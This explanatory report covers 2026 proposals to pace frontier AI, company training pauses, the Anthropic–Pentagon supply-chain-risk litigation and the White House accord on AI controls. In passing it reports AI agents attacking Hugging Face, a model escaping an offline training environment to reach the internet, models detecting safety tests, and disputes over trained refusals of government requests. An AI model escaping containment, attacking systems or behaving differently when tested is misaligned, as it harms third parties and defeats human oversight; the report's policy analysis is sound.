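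Others fear that such limits will go too far. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in control of how AI companies develop new models. But it objects to treating every use of AI in AI research as dangerous, because engineers have long used AI to improve AI and a broad ban would harm medicine, growth and security. Amodei's wait partly meets this objection, since researchers could keep using the models they already have.

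Someone would also have to decide which models a slowdown would cover. Anthropic's own rule applies to new models that advance the frontier, but Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger a loosely written rule.

### How far Altman, Musk and Hassabis went

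Altman's endorsement was the most specific. He agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He did not commit OpenAI to a particular rate of progress.

Musk's endorsement read only "Dario is right," and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no policy of his own. In August, according to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called Trump to stop a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. Musk may have changed his mind within a few weeks, but he has not said which limits he would now accept.

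Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This was consistent with his position in January. Google has nevertheless kept up a fast schedule, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

None of the three promised to slow down alone, and doing so was not part of the plan, since its second step depends on a joint agreement. But a promise that takes effect only when everyone else makes it requires no sacrifice until then. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the plan and told the laboratories to police themselves, so even a joint agreement might leave out a large American developer.

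### Proposals to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The signers include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

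The statement makes no exception for armed forces, so the ban would cover a military project to build superintelligence, but not existing military AI. The statement doesn't define when a model becomes superintelligent or propose an authority to check.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

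If Reason is right that the precursor clause covers some current models, the bill could stop the Pentagon's upgrades and also make it illegal for contractors to supply models that the armed forces already use. Common Dreams' summary mentions no military exemption, but Congress would almost certainly have to debate one before passing such a law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would not affect existing military software but would slow the arrival of its replacements.

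The American bill would bind only developers subject to American law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until it can be developed safely. It accepts that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that inspections could leak sensitive information. Amodei rejects a pause or a ban because he wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely.

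### What the companies have done

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause, announced in August, lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. It paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause suspicious activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

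OpenAI began the second pause on 20 September, after a model in a supposedly offline training environment reached a chatbot on the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI used AI agents to search its training environments for weaknesses. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access.

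OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents these pauses as examples of pacing, along with the company's decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and from there to the public. OpenAI's own staff conduct the reviews, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The company therefore decides both when to stop and when it has done enough to continue.

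Anthropic first moved away from slowing down. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. This fitted Amodei's argument in Davos that one side cannot slow down alone, but it removed the clearest condition under which Anthropic would have had to stop.

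Nine months later Anthropic voluntarily postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it can better detect misuse. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC.

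These are real setbacks in an industry where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and Anthropic's delay is six weeks so far, both far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

Embedded evaluation has also begun. Amodei says Anthropic is working with such evaluators, and a White House accord has encouraged other companies to take similar steps. METR's study of research at Anthropic shows the value and limits of this access, since the public learned the result but little of the evidence for it. According to thezvi, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

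### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Freedom Bunker. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". A company with a strong position gains if the law makes its competitors wait, and a reputation for caution may attract customers.

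Some critics therefore suspect that Anthropic missed its training schedule and relabelled the delay as restraint. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in late October, before the essay, and said the purpose was to guard against theft of the model's weights. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the delay and at least part of the reason are probably genuine. The prospectus does not show whether Anthropic would have delayed if that meant losing the lead.

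Critics also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Karpf says Amodei wants to require everyone to run the tests Anthropic already runs. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the plan gives officials power over AI without explaining who would control the officials. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that companies would continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval".

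Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this, because small developers would fall below its thresholds and the heaviest duties would apply to Anthropic itself and a few large rivals. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic also makes it hard to argue that the company controls the government. But a company can influence a law in Congress without the support of every department, and its lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its essays are.

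That lobbying has been weaker than the November proposals. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI wrote on X that Anthropic had supported only one federal AI bill. Common Dreams identifies it as an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now promises to make a stronger law one of his top priorities.

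The evaluators could also become captured by the companies they assess. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to accept supervisors, while METR needs a company's permission to enter. Karpf adds that evaluators who earn much less than the staff around them will be tempted to apply for jobs at the company. Legislation could fix part of this by guaranteeing access, paying evaluators from a levy on the industry and making them wait before joining companies they have assessed.

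David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks the companies can slow down without anyone's permission and that liability already gives them a reason to be careful. Liability helps when a victim can identify the company responsible and that company can pay, but it works less well for a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a safer supplier.

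### Slowing down while staying ahead

Another objection is that Amodei wants both a slower pace and a larger lead over China, and that these are incompatible. They can be compatible for a while. If export controls and better security slow Chinese companies by two months, American companies can spend two more months on safety without losing ground. American companies could also give up part of their existing lead to gain time for safety work, but they could use that time only once.

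The plan also gives China a reason to refuse the third step, since the essay proposes both that Beijing cooperate and that Washington restrict China's access to chips. An agreement is still possible, because nuclear rivals have negotiated while competing. But this conflict makes the early levels, which require China to give up little, much more realistic than a speed limit.

### The charge that Anthropic is racing

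The Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic from the other direction. On 18 November, the day before the listing, it published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the central charge is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pauses. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and their number passed 1,000 within a week.

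The evidence for this charge is fairly strong. METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

Amodei replies that a leading company can raise standards for the industry, because good safety practices attract staff and competitors then copy those practices. In his second essay he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators supports his argument, but other companies can copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safeguards. Even if Anthropic is racing despite its own warnings, that does not weaken the case for a binding law, because it is a good reason not to rely on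 voluntary promises.

### How a slowdown would reach the Pentagon

None of these proposals would require armed forces to stop using their current models, unless the Sanders–Casar bill's precursor clause covers those models. Slowing commercial frontier development would affect the Pentagon mainly by delaying new models.

Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the Pentagon should have a model in service within 30 days of its public release. If a company delays a release from 1 March to 30 April for more safety work, the Pentagon's deadline moves from 31 March to 30 May. The rule limits the delay between civilian and military use, but it doesn't set how quickly companies must release models.

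The effect on the military depends on how many companies slow down. If only one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks held back its models, the armed forces could use a competitor's. A joint standard or a law would delay all American models. It would also be fairer to cautious suppliers, which would not lose contracts for holding back.

Armed forces could avoid some of the delay by obtaining models before release. The NSA reportedly already uses Claude Mythos, which has had no general release, so the 30-day period never started. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with internal debates who say Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they have released. If a slowdown delayed releases but not training, the gap between private and public models would grow, and early access would become more valuable to a government. Limits on training would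 be harder to avoid this way, because the stronger model would not yet exist.

The Pentagon plans to train large models on its own classified data, but Amodei addresses his principles to AI companies. A law would have to specify whether a government department counts as a developer. Evaluators would also need security clearances to examine these models or the classified versions of commercial ones. If the law didn't address these issues, the most sensitive systems could receive less outside scrutiny than any others.

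Some of the proposals would help the Pentagon, which buys models from companies whose internal practices it can't easily inspect and has cut its own testing staff. Reports from embedded evaluators would give it a second opinion before it connected a new model to its networks. Mandatory testing before release would also leave less for military testers to do in their 30 days, although they would still have to test each military use themselves.

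| Proposal or policy | Who must comply | What it limits | What starts or ends the limit | Who checks | Military or classified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier companies, then governments | Rate of unchecked progress; later, self-improvement | Agreement among companies, then with China | Embedded evaluators; no settled method between states | Steps one and two bind companies; a treaty could bind states |
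| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier developers under US law | Training, release and use of new models to build successors | Safety thresholds; a wait of 60 to 90 days that an agency can extend | Evaluators, licensed testers and government | Addressed to companies; a law would have to settle the rest |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Ends with scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named | No exemption |
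| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Developers under US law | Superintelligence, precursor systems and advanced development | Permanent ban; the pause ends when federal rules are in place | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | No exemption in Common Dreams' summary |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | OpenAI | Some training and evaluation | Security incidents; ends when OpenAI is satisfied | OpenAI's own staff and board committee | Later models may reach the Pentagon later |
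| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Pentagon offices and their suppliers | Delay before military use: 30 days | Starts at public release | Two senior Pentagon officials, through monthly reports | Covers military use; sets no pace for training |

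## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

The Pentagon's best-known conflict with an AI company was about how finished models could be used, not how fast new ones were built. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon was allowed to make that designation.

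### From the July 2025 contract to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it one of the AI contracts of July 2025, with a two-year term. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the two uses that later caused the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

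In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". In his January memo, Hegseth made the same demand of every AI supplier, using the phrase "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. It eventually cut its original 25 pages to two conditions, according to a New York Times report summarised by Hindustan Times. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

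Two episodes made the Pentagon suspicious. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The record does not show why the executive asked. Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic did not object to that use.

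At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

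### The break and the removal order

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have prevented a firm that sews uniforms from using Claude for its accounts. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power.

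Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael had set out the reasoning for it in four pages the day before. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company's "hostile" conduct in the press had raised the risk. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon. The war with Iran had already begun, and the military was reportedly using Claude in it.

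### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that give the risk similar names but define it differently. Congress created the authority in section 3252 of title 10 after becoming concerned in 2010 about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
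| Who may cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Which court ruled | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |
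| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures in her case on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's choice of AI supplier "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

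### The Air Force's order and its reversal

That last distinction is difficult to apply when a model sits inside other companies' software. In mid-July several of the largest defence contractors received a letter requiring software in weapons and control systems for Air Force work to be free of Anthropic products by 1 September, when the 180 days ran out. Companies that failed to comply risked their business with the Pentagon, according to the report that Hindustan Times summarises.

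About a month later, the same contractors learned that they did not have to remove the products from Air Force systems and networks immediately, though this guidance could change depending on the litigation. The Pentagon still had a legal basis for the July order, because the D.C. Circuit had left the second designation in force. The reversal suggests that removal was harder, or less urgent, than the designation had implied. Contractors that had moved fastest to replace Claude may have spent money unnecessarily.

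### The California ruling

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252, because an adversary sabotages a system secretly and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly in a contract negotiation. She also found that a supplier does not become an enemy of the United States by asking questions and insisting on terms.

The technical evidence also went against the Pentagon. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Each new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and outside cloud providers before it goes into service. The government produced no evidence against this and stopped defending Michael's warning about interference during an operation. Instead it argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. It conceded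 that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference was its distrust of Anthropic.

Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo cited the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for the designation, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had become public. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before it was designated. Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating with the company, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, as Lin wrote that it was free to choose its suppliers but could not punish a company for criticising it.

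### Judge Katsas's opinion and Judge Henderson's dissent

Four weeks later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Both had questioned at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

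Katsas's argument depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic acknowledged that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas reasoned that this training changes how the product works, and so counts as manipulation in the ordinary sense of arranging or controlling something. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes his view that the statute's application depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company had "noble intentions".

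In his view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", MeriTalk reports. Claude had already refused some requests from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. He also let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of checking each use of Claude, according to the National Law Review.

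The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. Anthropic had a chance to contest the decision afterwards, which Katsas considered enough given the need to act quickly. On the retaliation claim, he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views.

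Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee like both of her colleagues, dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Under a common rule of interpretation, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the listed items, so she limited the phrase to subversive or deceptive acts. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any contractor that resists the secretary's terms could now face the same choice between giving in and being treated as a national security threat.

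Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. The majority's definition is also so broad that, as the National Law Review points out, it could cover a software company that sends out updates or can cut off a customer for not paying. But the text supports Katsas in one respect, because Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law and "an adversary" in the older one. A broken system is also just as dangerous to troops even if the supplier meant well.

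### Whether both rulings can stand

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about motive, since the statute she applied required a hostile motive and his did not. That difference reconciles their readings of the law, but not their accounts of what happened. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the majority found no causal link. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also notes this inconsistency. Katsas is probably right that Anthropic would not have been designated if it had accepted the term. It is less clear that a company that refused quietly would have been designated, because Michael's memo lists the "public relations" campaign among the reasons.

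The courts also differed on whether Anthropic could enforce its limits on Pentagon use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic could enforce them through training. Both can be true, because the company cannot change a model already in service but can train the next one to refuse more. Claude's known refusals are weak evidence of the risk that Anthropic would do so. The main example comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

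On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the court on 18 November to deny the request, so the parties had evidently not settled by then. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

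### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a software developer should not be able to restrict the armed forces in the middle of an operation. Suppose that dozens of drones are approaching a base and its crew has seconds to let software choose which to shoot down. If the developer's objection to autonomous weapons stops the software from doing so, people may die before anyone can reach the company. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's funding or change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Anthropic's executives. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

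The problem is worse because Claude reached the military partly through contractors' products. A commander might not know that a planning tool contained Claude, let alone which tasks it would refuse. Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from those tools. This is the best reason for a designation instead of an ordinary cancellation, although Lin noted that Michael did not mention it in his memo and that procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors.

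Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a moderate case for the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the Pentagon must be able to rely on a supplier whose model is critical to a mission.

The evidence supports only part of this argument. Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during a battle. A refusal trained into a model could still surprise a crew, but the Pentagon can check for refusals by rehearsing its missions with the model before deploying it. Such tests are less reassuring than Lin's order implies, because recent models can often detect them. But that problem applies to every supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

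Michael's account of the 4 December meeting is more damaging to Anthropic, because an exception that requires a call to the company would give its staff a role in an operation. A fixed ban avoids this problem, since commanders know about it in advance and can plan to use something else, as they plan around an aircraft's range.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each refusal. It objected to fully autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and did not question the military's expertise. Anthropic's later drone tests partly support him, since no model could reliably hit camouflaged vehicles. This objection should weaken as models improve. Accepting this limit would also have changed little for the Pentagon at the time, because Hegseth says that humans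 make all lethal decisions anyway. However, the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of full autonomy for later.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly because, it argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Agencies once needed many people to read and compare large numbers of records, which limited what they could learn about ordinary citizens. A model can combine someone's posts, purchases and movements in minutes, and each piece of data may be lawful to hold. Permission for "any lawful use" therefore includes any such surveillance that Congress has not yet forbidden. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

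In principle, Congress should close such gaps, not a company, and a single supplier's ban protects citizens poorly because the Pentagon can buy another model. But a company does not take over Congress's role by declining to sell a service. The Pentagon would have been justified if it had ended the contract and accepted Amodei's offer of a handover, and neither court denied its right to do that.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

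OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Altman wrote on X that it included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These terms sound close to Anthropic's position, but differ in who can change the limits. The passages that OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and excluded autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

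OpenAI relied partly on technical safeguards around its models, called a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to staff. He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight. A safeguard that blocks a request can be more effective than a clause the supplier cannot monitor, as long as the Pentagon does not have the safeguard removed.

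Google and xAI have said less in public about their limits. The 1 May agreements on classified networks cover both companies, and the wording "lawful operational use" gives them no separate say over limits on use. Some of their staff would have preferred that they had one. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit lists employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

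Accepting the term does not remove the legal risk. All these companies train their models to refuse some requests, which is also manipulation under Katsas's definition. OpenAI's safety layer seems to fit that definition at least as well as Claude's training does. The Pentagon has no reason to use the power against suppliers it is happy with, but it could do so in a future disagreement.

### The price of limits and the price of slowing down

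Limiting how the military uses AI and slowing AI development are separate demands. A delay in development would not have settled how the Pentagon could use the models it already had, and Anthropic's two conditions did not delay the military's access to any model. Anthropic could have refused both uses while training its next model at full speed, and it more or less did. In the same month as its break with the Pentagon, it dropped its commitments to pause training unilaterally. OpenAI, by contrast, accepted "all lawful purposes" in February and stopped some of its training in August and September.

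The government's supporters sometimes combine the two. In November a think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief that cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those warnings give the Pentagon some reason to worry about Anthropic's technology, but they concern frontier models in general, so they apply equally to the Pentagon's other suppliers.

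So far, a company has lost more in its dealings with the government by refusing to allow a use of its technology than by slowing development. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Much of the expected damage did not happen, because Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month. The company's reported valuation later passed $900 billion, which the D.C. Circuit cited as a reason to doubt the harm to its reputation. A small supplier that depends on defence contracts might not survive the same treatment.

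OpenAI, by contrast, received no designation for its pauses and kept its place on the Pentagon's networks. A company that slows down mainly risks losing sales, since Hegseth made quick access to the newest models a main criterion for buying. Section 4713 also seems hard to apply to a delay, because a supplier can hardly manipulate the operation of a model it has not delivered.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning gives companies that still want to limit military use an incentive that may not help safety. Katsas worried most about restrictions that a developer trains into a model, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to put its limits in the contract instead of the training. The Pentagon would then have a more predictable tool. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and a company in that position would have to trust its customer to report any breach.

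## How the US government has rejected and imposed restraint

The Trump administration refuses to slow frontier AI development in general, but it has held back particular models and, in one case, a line of research. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Three months later, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax.

### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

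Trump responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In another post that day, quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

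Trump was therefore rejecting new rules while claiming wide powers to act without them. A reasonable argument for this position is that a law slowing every developer also delays models that endanger nobody, whereas officials with existing powers can act against the one model that does. But Congress created those powers for other purposes. Export controls can keep a model away from foreigners but cannot make it follow instructions, and criminal law applies only after someone has broken it.

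Trump's tone softened during the autumn. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice.

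In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary promises and case-by-case action, which his administration has mostly used.

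### The White House Accord

The main voluntary promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company promises four layers of control over its frontier models:

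1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

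Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord names no common auditor or method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own evaluator and tests until those standards exist. None of the four layers gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a model that fails an audit.

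The accord addresses a real weakness. OpenAI's managers had missed the significance of warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, and a board committee that hears from several teams might have connected them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

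The provisions that The Western Journal quotes, which make up most of the accord, do not mention military use or exempt armed forces. The controls should therefore apply to a signatory's model whether a civilian or a soldier uses it. But the promises come from companies, and do not limit what the Pentagon does with a model or cover models it trains itself.

Of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the accord, while Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection did not. Microsoft's chief executive and two leaders of Palantir, which builds Maven, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Palantir mostly uses other companies' models, which may explain why it didn't sign an accord about developing them.

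### The June order on early access

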